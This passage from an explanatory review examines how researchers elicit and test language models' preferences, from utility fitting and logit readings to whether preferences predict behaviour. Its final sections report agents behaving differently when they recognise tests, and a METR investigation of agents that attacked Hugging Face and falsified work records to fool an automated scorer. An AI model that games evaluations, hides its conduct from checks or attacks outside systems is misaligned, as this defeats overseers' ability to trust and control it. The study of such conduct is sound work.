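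An economist who assumes that tastes are fixed and one who thinks that people come to like what they often hear could make the same prediction about a concertgoer, so her behaviour wouldn't show whether her taste or her skill had changed. The difference doesn't matter for predicting her next ticket purchase, and the assumption of fixed tastes is useful mainly because it makes economists look for causes they can measure. But someone who wants to know what she desires needs to know which of the two changed, and the assumption rules out a change in taste from the start.

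### Predicting from character

People often predict one another's behaviour from character rather than from particular preferences. For example, they expect a colleague to hand in a lost wallet because she has been honest about other things. In 1968, the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that such predictions are much less accurate than people think. According to Meier and Sprenger, he found that correlations between people's behaviour in slightly different situations rarely exceed 0.2 to 0.3.

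Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person, just as a single question is a poor test of how much someone knows. In four studies, he averaged people's behaviour over more and more occasions and found that the correlations between the averages rose to high levels.

The arithmetic shows how both can be right. Suppose that any two of a person's acts, scored for honesty, correlate at 0.2. Then 20 percent of the variation in each score reflects a lasting difference between people, and 80 percent is peculiar to the occasion. Averaging *k* acts keeps the lasting part and divides the variance of the rest by *k*. This gives two formulas:

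- Two averages of *k* acts correlate at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/*k*).
- An average of *k* acts correlates with one new act at 0.2 / √(0.2 + 0.8/*k*).

| Acts in each average | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

Watching for longer makes the observer much better at predicting averages, but it soon stops helping him predict single acts. However long he watched, the values in the last column would never rise above √0.2, or about 0.45.

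Suppose an observer has seen 25 acts by each of two colleagues and predicts which of them will behave more honestly. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the prediction will be correct about 83 percent of the time for their next 25 acts combined, but only about 64 percent of the time for their next single act. An employer deciding whom to trust with the accounts for a year can therefore rely on character more than someone predicting who will return a particular wallet. Averaging probably also helps to explain why the general factor from Frey and colleagues' 39 measures was so much more stable than many of the tasks that went into it.

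These figures apply when the new acts come from the same mixture of situations as the old ones. In 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake reported a study of conscientiousness among college students. Averaging over several occasions made the students look much more consistent in any one kind of behaviour, such as punctuality, but it did far less to show that students who were conscientious in one way were also conscientious in others.

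Mischel later worked with Yuichi Shoda on a different way to describe character, which records what a person does in each kind of situation. Two children might lose their tempers equally often, one when other children tease him and the other when adults tell him off. An observer who knows these patterns can predict which child will have trouble with a strict new teacher. An observer who has watched them only in the playground has no basis for that prediction, even after many hours there.

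## Eliciting preferences from language models

An observer can question a language model in ways that would be impossible with a person. He can ask the same question thousands of times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier questions can't affect later answers, as they did in Davidson's experiments. With some models, he can also read the numbers that determine each answer. But a model learns to write from human text, and developers then train it further to give the kinds of answers people approve of. It can therefore give consistent answers about its preferences whether or not anything in it works like a desire.

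### The usual procedure

Researchers usually work in four steps:

1. They write a list of outcomes, each a short sentence such as "You receive a kayak."
2. They show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which it would prefer, allowing only the letter as an answer. Then they swap the two and ask again.
3. They fit a utility to each outcome from the shares of answers.
4. They use these utilities to predict held-out choices.

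Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set this pattern in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes, from a gift of 10 dollars to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 23 models, all released by the end of 2024. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. They gave the model each prompt ten times, then fitted a version of Thurstone's model that lets the amount of noise differ between outcomes.

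Models that did better on a standard knowledge test tended to choose more decisively, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes in these models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples of options produced circular preferences, compared with 25 percent under random choice. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have coherent value systems, which emerge without anyone designing them.

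### Exchange rates between lives

To compare how a model values lives in different groups of people, they measured the utility it assigned to different numbers of lives *N* in each group and fitted the curve *a* ln *N* + *b*. They used these curves to work out how many lives in one group had the same utility as a given number in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued about ten lives in the United States as much as one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives as much as one atheist life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

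These ratios are sensitive to the slope of the curve. If two groups have the same *a*, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the gap in *b* divided by *a*. With a gap of 0.7, the rate is about 2 to 1 if *a* is 1, 10 to 1 if *a* is 0.3 and more than 100 to 1 if *a* is 0.15. A small *a* means the number of lives hardly affects the model's choices. So a rate of ten to one may come from a mild preference between countries combined with little sensitivity to numbers, which is a different fault from valuing an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one. An evaluator could check by offering the trade directly. If the model does value the lives at ten to one, it should choose one life in Japan over five in the United States.

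### What a good fit leaves open

A utility function can predict most choices and still fail on the difficult ones. Suppose that 80 percent of held-out pairs are easy, such as a kayak versus an asteroid strike, and that the fitted utilities predict 99 percent of these choices but only 60 percent of the close ones. Overall accuracy is still about 91 percent. Circular choices are also rarer when the options are far apart in utility, as Davidson and Marschak found with wagers.

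A good fit also does not show whose preferences the utilities describe. Mazeika and colleagues began some prompts by telling a model that it was a particular American politician. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One model can therefore produce very different utilities in different roles. When the prompt names no role, the model may still answer as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to portray.

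The researchers also used linear probes, which predict something from a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, on some of the models. These probes predicted an outcome's utility from the activity while the model read that outcome alone. In larger models, they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't arise only when the model compares two options. But a probe can pick up information that plays no part in the choice. For example, if the activity records how much money an outcome involves and how many people it harms, some weighted sum of the two will roughly match the ranking. A better test would be to alter the activity that the probe reads and check whether the choices change.

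### Reading the scores behind an answer

A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary before it writes each one. A program then picks a token at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. This is the logit model of choice, with the scores as utilities and τ as the size of the noise. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the match is exact when a model has to answer with one token. If a model's developer has published its internal numbers, an observer can therefore read the utilities instead of estimating them from choices.

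This avoids the problem of choices that never vary. When one option was plainly better, the gap between the two options' scores averaged 6.1 in the open models Buchanan and Foster tested. With a gap of that size, a model sampled at a temperature of 1 would choose the better option 99.8 percent of the time.

Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models choices between investment portfolios, describing each by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They read the scores of seven open models. For the other five, they mostly had to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers. They ran six tests:

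- Completeness: how much probability the model gives to the letters on offer.
- Reflexivity: how evenly it divides its choices between two identical portfolios.
- Monotonicity: whether it favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
- Continuity: whether it passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually goes from worse than another to better.
- Transitivity: whether its choices between pairs avoid circles.
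- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same after the researchers add a third that is worse than both.

Every model scored a perfect 1 on monotonicity and continuity. The other scores varied:

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
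| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
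| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

A reflexivity score of 0.836 corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42 between identical portfolios, and a score of 0 means that the model always picks the same letter. An independence score of 0.5 means that adding the third portfolio tripled the odds between the first two or cut them to a third. Gemma 4's score corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15. The Claude and GPT models' scores are less certain because random variation in a limited number of answers lowers them.

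A model's ranking of portfolios is fairly stable, but the strength of its preference depends on things that should make no difference. This matters when the choice is close, though not when two portfolios are identical, since either answer then leads to the same investment. Buchanan and Foster presented pairs to the open models in both orders and counted how often position alone decided the answer. It never did when one portfolio was plainly better, but it did in 14 percent of pairs that traded return against risk and 42 percent of pairs chosen to have equal utility.

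### Correcting for position

An evaluator who can read the model's scores can remove most of this effect by averaging them over both orders. Suppose a portfolio scores 3 points more than its rival when it comes first and 1 point more when it comes second. The model's preference for the portfolio is the average, 2 points, and coming first adds 1 point. Evaluators who see only the answers can average those over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, but they lose some information. Suppose the preference is 0.5 points and coming first adds 2. The model chooses its preferred portfolio 92 percent of the time when it comes first and 18 percent when it comes second, an average of 55 percent. Without the effect of position, the model would choose that portfolio 62 percent of the time.

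Mazeika and colleagues suggest that when a model answers "A" whichever order the options are in, it is expressing indifference in a forced choice. GPT-4o did this when offered 3,000 dollars or a car. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to 10,000 dollars, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to 1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities more accurate. However, a fixed bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern, because it would determine the answer only when the model's preference was weaker than the bias. The evidence therefore supports averaging, but doesn't show that the model is expressing indifference.

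Letting a model reason in writing before it answers may not reduce the effect of an option's position. The effect grew in the four small models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the effect of being first rose from the equivalent of about 4.5 percentage points of extra return to about 14 points.

### Whether a score is a strength of desire

Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude to risk by fitting the formula

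*V* = return − β × (return² + standard deviation²),

with both quantities in percent. A higher β means more dislike of risk. All 12 models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. Compare a portfolio with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30 with one that has a return of 14 and a standard deviation of 40. The riskier one has the higher *V* if β is below about 0.005, so Qwen 3 (14B), at 0.003, should choose it and GPT-4o, at 0.007, should not.

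For some models, β depended heavily on the wording. Listing the same portfolios in a compact table cut β for Llama 3.1 (8B) from 0.0091 to 0.00015, enough to change which of these two portfolios it should choose. But this model hardly favours either. Its fitted scores imply it would choose the safer one about 53 percent of the time with the original wording and about 48 percent with the table. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 with all three wordings.

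An extra percentage point of return moved the scores of Gemma 4 about 38 times as much as those of Llama 3.1 (8B). Gemma 4 may simply answer every question more decisively, so this doesn't show that it wants money 38 times as much. Nor does the match with the random utility model show that the scores measure preferences, because the match holds for any next word. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" scores far above "London", but that gap doesn't reflect a desire. When a model compares portfolios, the gap may reflect its confidence that a financial adviser would recommend one of them. An evaluator could test this by also asking which portfolio an adviser would recommend. If the gaps were the same for every pair, the evaluator would have no reason to think that the question about preference measured anything beyond that confidence.

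If a desire is a disposition to bring something about, the gap measures at least a disposition to write one letter rather than another. It measures a disposition to bring about the portfolio itself only if it follows the portfolio when the letters, wording and other options change. The order of the models' preferences meets this condition fairly well, but the size of the gaps often does not. The fitted formula explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the open models' gaps when the researchers used pairs picked to give precise estimates. With randomly chosen pairs, it explained only 48 to 71 percent, although part of the drop may be because random pairs differ less and leave less variation to explain.

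Buchanan and Foster also trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow their formula, one with a β of 0.0001 and the other with 0.0045. Their method then recovered values of 0.000087 and 0.00456 from pairs that the models had not seen in training. They report that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but their standard errors put both outside. The result shows that training can give a model a chosen attitude to risk, at least for choices like these. It only weakly supports reading an ordinary model's scores as desires, because the training adjusted the scores directly to match the formula.

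### Letting the model decline to choose

In forced choices, an agent with no preference looks much like one with a weak preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects comparisons between stated and revealed preferences. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, drawing the pairs from 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which different actions favoured different values. They call the choices in these dilemmas revealed preferences, but neither kind of answer had real consequences, so this report counts both as stated preferences.

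The researchers ranked the values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In some versions, the model could also answer that the options were equal or that it depended on the circumstances:

| Comparing values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 (405B) |
| May stay neutral | Must choose | Much higher for many models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 (405B) |
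| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

Llama's stated values seem to have little to do with its choices under the first format, but seem to match them fairly well under the second. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the improvement to neutral answers, which they say filter out weak comparisons where a forced answer is mostly noise. That is plausible, since at least 48 percent of each model's answers about values were neutral when it had the option.

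The low correlations in the last row don't show that the models' values conflict with their choices. Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers before ranking the values, and some models were neutral in nearly every dilemma. If a model is neutral in 98 percent of the dilemmas, only 60 remain for ranking 16 values.

A neutral answer can also hide a preference. A model trained to avoid taking sides might answer "depends" when asked about two values but pick the same one every time it has to choose. An evaluator can distinguish this from indifference by forcing a choice on the same pairs, in both orders and several wordings. A model with a hidden preference should keep choosing the same value, while an indifferent model's choice should vary with the order and wording.

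### Names and numbers

Models also make regular choices about things that hardly matter. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two numbers, two first names or two invented city names. They presented about 200 pairs of each kind in both orders, with 50 wordings of the question.

All five models favoured larger numbers, which won 70 to 79 percent of the time. Names that were more popular for babies born in 2020 won 65 to 75 percent of the time, while those more popular in 1960 won only 34 to 42 percent. Most models also favoured names that begin with a vowel, and some favoured the soft sounds of "bouba", a made-up word that people tend to match with round shapes. These patterns are unlikely to be accidents of the list, because larger numbers won 41 to 55 percent of the time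 when the researchers ranked the numbers at random.

An agent that always chose the option with the larger number would pass every test of consistency, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. Consistent choices are therefore weak evidence that a model cares about anything. A bias towards larger numbers could also distort other measurements. If a model favours 100 over 10 regardless of what is being counted, an evaluator who varies the number of lives or dollars may mistake this bias for concern about lives or money.

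Blumer and colleagues found that small changes in wording could make some of these regularities appear or disappear. Sometimes the reason is obvious. For instance, asking which name the model would select first might favour names early in the alphabet. More often they could see no reason for the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 also chose whichever name came first 82 percent of the time, compared with 51 to 57 percent for the other four models.

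### Judging somebody else's preferences

Some programs use a language model to judge what a user wants. The user describes her tastes, the model estimates what she would pay for various items, and another program uses those estimates to choose for her. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such estimates agree with one another. It examines the models' judgements of a person, so it doesn't show whether the models have stable preferences of their own.

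The researchers asked the model for the most a user would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. Suppose the model estimates that a user would pay up to 400 dollars for a direct flight and 300 for a flight with a stop, and the tickets cost 250 and 200. The direct flight leaves the user 150 dollars better off and the other leaves her 100, so the flight with a stop should have to be 50 dollars cheaper to match it. If the model's answer is 90 dollars instead, no single pair of values fits all its answers. The researchers also compared two offers both directly and through a third, since the price changes through the third offer should add up to the direct one.

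Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers so that random variation would not count as inconsistency. They found large and persistent disagreements across six models for flights, apartments and hotels, particularly between the two kinds of question. A program that relies on such estimates may therefore recommend a different flight depending on how its designer phrased the questions.

People give inconsistent answers when they choose between bets and then price them, so a model that imitated people closely might fail this test too. Passing it wouldn't show that the model was right about the user, because, as Ford and colleagues note, estimates can agree perfectly with one another and still misrepresent what she wants.

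### Checks for an evaluator

An evaluator who wants to measure a model's own preferences can test for most of these problems:

| What to check | What to do | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Ask about each pair both ways round | The same letter wins both times |
| Wording | Fit utilities separately for several wordings and sets of labels | Close pairs change places |
| Abstention | Allow "equal" and "depends", then force a choice on the same pairs | Most answers are neutral, and the forced ones vary |
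| Repetition | Draw several complete answers to each prompt | The model's reasoning leads to different choices |
| Unrelated options | Add a third option that is worse than both | The odds between the first two change |

Asking a language model the same question repeatedly is less informative than doing so with a person. If the model answers with a single letter, the prompt fixes the probability of each letter, so asking ten times only gives a rough estimate of probabilities that the evaluator may be able to read directly. At a temperature of zero, every answer should be the same. Repetition matters more when the model reasons first, because the reasoning can differ each time, as Smolin and Wilder found with reported probabilities.

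Asking about all 124,750 pairs in both orders, ten times each, takes about 2.5 million answers, and running the other checks on every pair would take more. An evaluator can avoid most of this by first fitting utilities to a sample of pairs, then running the checks on a few hundred close pairs, where position and wording are most likely to change the answer. He can then apply a version of Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, ranking one outcome above another only if the model favours it in every order and wording, with and without the extra option. The ranking will have gaps where the model's answers depend on how he asks.

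## Whether a language model's elicited preferences predict what it does

A model can give the same ranking however the questions are ordered and worded, even if that ranking affects only its answers to questions about preferences. To test for other effects, researchers elicit the model's preferences in one set of conversations and check whether they predict what it does on a different task in another set. They have some reason to expect a poor match, since the models that diagnosed patients often made decisions that didn't fit the costs they reported.

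### Donations and reading questions

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five models for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They describe the models only as leading ones from two companies. They listed 72 possible donation recipients and asked each model which it preferred from every pair. They then calculated Elo ratings from the answers, as chess federations do from game results. They also asked the models to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

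The researchers then gave the models other things to do in separate conversations:

| What the models did | How it related to their preferences |
|---|---|
| Advised a user which of two recipients to donate to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Divided 100,000 dollars among 36 recipients | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refused to advise on a pair | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
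| Answered reading questions to win money for a recipient | Two models did better for preferred recipients, one did worse and two showed no clear relation |
| Refused to answer a reading question | One model refused more for less-preferred recipients, one refused less, one showed no clear relation and two never refused |
| Carried out longer research and computer security tasks to earn donations | No significant difference in any model |

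The models' advice matched their elicited preferences more closely than the two measures of preference matched each other. That may be because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question to a model, especially when both ask about one pair at a time. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have led the models to use their own rankings. The result still matters because users who ask for donation advice will get the model's ranking without knowing that it has one.

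The refusals are more informative, since nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. But a model trained to avoid controversy might rank contested recipients low and also decline to discuss them, without either causing the other. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational. They also found that the reasons models gave for refusing could depend on the recipient. When the money would go to a recipient it ranked lower, one model was more likely to object that answering a reading question would be cheating.

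On the reading questions, even the clearest effect was tiny. The model with the strongest relation between preference and accuracy, a correlation of 0.64, answered 88.9 percent of questions correctly at one end of its ranking and 89.5 percent at the other, a difference of about 64 questions out of 9,427. The correlation could be so high because averaging over thousands of questions removes most of the random variation. The longer tasks had too few attempts to reveal an effect of this size. Their comparisons covered only the five most and five least preferred recipients, which gave at most 1,325 attempts on each side for the research tasks and 400 for the security tasks.

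### Writing for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would write better if success brought about an outcome they preferred. The researchers first fitted utilities to each model's choices, using the same kind of procedure as Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes included saving people of various religions and nationalities, saving animals and enacting policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average.

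The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged each pair of entries in both orders without knowing which outcome each entry would fund.

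Zhou and Ackerman used the same kind of contest to test other ways of influencing the writing. These are the results when ties are left out:

| Entry | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred outcome | Money for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Children's hospital, plus a plea for maximum effort | Children's hospital alone | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
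| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The wording about essayists changed to suit the task. The preferred outcomes did not reliably win for any model on any of the four tasks, but the plea for effort reliably won in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

Excluding ties exaggerates the difference in the first result. The judges declared a tie in 54 percent of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and dispreferred outcomes. If each tie counts as half a win, the share for preferred outcomes falls to about 50.6 percent. A preferred outcome also made the reports on technical failures less than two words longer, while a plea for effort added about 66 words.

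### Why the preferred outcomes made no difference

The models might already have been writing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman have good evidence against this for their own tasks, because a plea for effort improved entries that could already win money for a children's hospital. This evidence doesn't apply to the yes-or-no reading questions that Slama and colleagues used. A model may always answer those as well as it can, since they leave less room for polish than an essay does.

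Another possibility is that the outcomes motivated the models equally. An agent gains from extra effort by

(increase in its chance of winning) × (value it places on the outcome) − (cost of the effort).

An agent that doesn't mind effort should do its best for any outcome it values at all, so it would work as hard to save one jellyfish as to save 1,000 people. Comparing its work for a preferred outcome and a less preferred one could then show no difference, even if it wanted both. But it should still write better when lives are at stake than when nothing is. Zhou and Ackerman compared entries written for preferred outcomes with entries to a competition that mentioned no outcome, and found that even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not improve the writing.

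The models may not have believed the promise. Few people would expect a sponsor to save 1,000 lives because of an essay, and somebody who badly wants money may still ignore an email that promises her a million. Zhou and Ackerman point out that the models wrote worse entries in the same kind of competition when the promised outcome was harmful, so the outcome did affect their writing. But this could have happened even if the models didn't believe the promise, because developers train models to avoid helping with harm. A model trained this way may write a shorter, weaker essay whenever a prompt mentions a harmful plan, whether or not it expects anyone to carry out the plan.

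A more convincing test would let an agent see the consequences of its work. For example, the experimenter could make a real donation after each piece of good work, confirm it to the agent, and change the recipient after several rounds. If the agent's work still didn't vary with the recipient, disbelief would be a much less plausible explanation.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the elicited preferences are not desires that motivate the models. A model can rank outcomes without being disposed to bring any of them about, much as an auctioneer can rank paintings without wanting to own one. This fits the results for lives and animals well, but the harmful outcomes are a partial exception. Zhou and Ackerman chose them because developers had probably trained the models against them, and did not include them in the fitted rankings. If included, they would presumably have ranked near the bottom,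 and the rankings would have predicted worse work for those outcomes.

The main results also show a faint sign of this. Zhou and Ackerman sorted the comparisons by the gap in utility, and in the tenth with the largest gaps, preferred outcomes won 57.3 percent of the time. Win rates did not rise steadily with the gap, so the result may be chance. But the lowest-ranked policies included a national ban on abortion, and the models may have written slightly worse for policies they had learned to oppose.

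The elicited preferences might also affect only some kinds of task. A request for advice calls for a comparison between recipients, so a model's ranking of them can decide the answer, but the ranking may play no part in how the model writes an essay on another subject. This would explain why Slama and colleagues found strong effects on advice and weak ones on performance. It would also make Zhou and Ackerman's suggestion that misaligned preferences of this kind are "not necessarily a safety concern" less reassuring. A model that ranks one nationality's lives above another's could give biased advice about aid even if it weren't motivated to act on that ranking in any other way.

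Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for their weak results. Training a model to be helpful may suppress its preferences whenever it performs a task for a user, in which case they could reappear when it is less clear what would help. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training text that have little influence except when a question elicits them. Comparing versions of one model with more and less helpfulness training could help distinguish these explanations. Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to test the most capable models of 2026, and their results mostly come from answers written without prior reasoning. When they repeated the essay task with reasoning switched on, they again found no effect.

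### Tasks that models say they want to do

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable when the researchers repeated the question, and varied sensibly between tasks. For example, the models rated explaining code high and counting to a billion low.

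A model's ratings of tasks predicted some of its behaviour. When the researchers offered it two tasks and required it to carry out the one it chose, it tended to choose the task it had rated higher in a separate conversation. When it chose the same task both times they asked, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other on average. The ratings also correlated with another model's assessment of the quality of the work, at 0.33 for ratings made before the task and 0.41 for those made afterwards.

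The result about choice is good evidence that the ratings measure something that affects what the models do. The result about performance is harder to interpret because Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks. A model may rate a task highly because it predicts that it will do the task well, in which case the rating needn't influence its performance. Some tasks, such as counting to a billion in one answer, are impossible for any model, whatever its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

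In another experiment, Nahum and colleagues kept the task the same and put short messages before it. Offering a 1,000-dollar reward raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose the task, but improved their work only in some cases. Telling them that the task was too difficult and there was "no point in trying hard" reliably made the work worse. That message is close to an instruction to make less effort, the reverse of Zhou and Ackerman's plea. Both experiments show that models adjust their work when a prompt tells them how hard to try, but not that they work harder to get something they want.

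### From questionnaires to games

If preferences are tied to one kind of task, those measured in a questionnaire may fail in a game, while those measured in one game may carry over to another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this with Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. They used 15 choice tests, ten of them established in economics and psychology, and three games that researchers use to study cooperation:

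- In a public goods game, each player can contribute tokens to a fund that benefits both.
- In a collective-risk game, the players may suffer a loss unless they contribute enough between them.
- In a common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse if they take too much.

The model's partner was a program that followed a rule stated in the prompt. All three games also affected the environment, and the prompt listed these effects separately from the players' earnings.

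Abels and colleagues assumed that each model valued outcomes, apart from a fixed scale, by the formula

*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *eE*.

Here *X* is the model's own money, *Y* its partner's money and *E* the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* set the importance of money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. They fitted these weights jointly with the model's errors, such as looking only one round ahead or repeating its last move, to avoid mistaking poor planning for selfishness.

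The value of *a* can decide how a model plays. Suppose that only money matters, and that each token the model contributes to the public fund returns 0.6 tokens to the model and gives 0.9 to its partner. The model then loses 0.4 per token and its partner gains 0.9. If *a* is 0.5, contributing a token is worth 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.25, so the model should contribute everything it has. If *a* is 0, it should contribute nothing. It switches from nothing to everything when *a* is about 0.31.

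In the choice tests, all three models valued their own and their partner's money about equally, with *a* close to 0.5, but *a* was close to 0 in all three games. The models usually gave the environment much less weight in the games too. The researchers then used the choice tests to predict play in the last round, which has no later rounds to plan for. Every model earned more for itself than predicted in every game, so poor planning alone can't explain the difference.

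The models may treat a question about dividing money as a test of fairness, and a game as something to win. Neither had real stakes for the models, so the games don't necessarily reveal their true preferences any better than the tests do. Abels and colleagues also used only one description of each game. Describing the partner as a colleague, for example, might have changed how the models played.

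To test whether preferences carried over between games, the researchers told the models what to care about, using 23 profiles such as a player who cares only about the environment. They estimated preferences and errors from choices in one game and used both to predict choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those that assumed the model followed its instructions perfectly. Choices in the collective-risk game were the most useful for predicting choices in the other two games.

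This is encouraging, but it doesn't directly show that one game predicts another better than the choice tests do, because the researchers compared the transferred predictions with an ideal player who followed the instructions and tested the predictions from elicitation on models with no profile. The inferred weights allow a more direct comparison. For money and the environment, weights from one game generally matched those from another better than weights from the choice tests did. For concern about the partner, no source was clearly better.

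Results also sometimes differed between games. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game. A model can therefore behave consistently in one setting and pursue something different in another, like the agent that kept running to the end of the level after researchers moved the coin.

### When the agent thinks somebody is testing it

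A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. A dinner guest who takes the last apple only when nobody is watching has a stable preference, but an observer in the room will never see her take it. A model might similarly hold back to pass the test. It might also do so without that aim, if its training taught it to respond in a particular way to text that looks like an exam.

Suppose an agent cheats on 2 percent of tasks when it thinks it is being tested, and on 30 percent when it doesn't. It mistakes one real task in ten for a test, so it cheats on 27.2 percent of real tasks. What an evaluator sees depends on how often it recognises his tests:

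| Share of tests the agent recognises | Cheating the evaluator sees | Cheating on real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% | 27.2% |
| 50% | 16.0% | 27.2% |
| 90% | 4.8% | 27.2% |

If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested. Removing whatever makes the tests recognisable, or comparing the results with records of the agent's ordinary work, would help more. Slama and colleagues list this problem among the limits of their study, and cite a 2025 finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised tests of whether it behaved as intended. They say it is unclear how recognition would have affected their own results.

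A related investigation, published in August 2026, measured how often agents changed what an observer would see. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, and that many looked for ways to falsify those records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7 percent of the records it examined.

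The figure shows that some agents act on their beliefs about what an evaluator will look at. It doesn't show how often models recognise a test, or what these agents would have done if they had expected nobody to check. It also isn't a typical rate, because METR was examining agents that had found one another and were already discussing how to cheat.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

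METR concluded that the agents in the attack seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked. It judged the obvious motive, stealing the answers to the test, less likely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave that motive when it covered OpenAI's first report.

The main reason to prefer METR's explanation is that the agents already had a way to get the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, because of faults in the test that its designers hadn't noticed. Within hours of making contact on 8 July, agents had found a general way to work out the answer to any task. They didn't think they could use it, since they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer. By the time the attack began on 11 July, more answers would have been of little use to them, but they might have learned from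 information about the scorer how to get a dishonest answer accepted.

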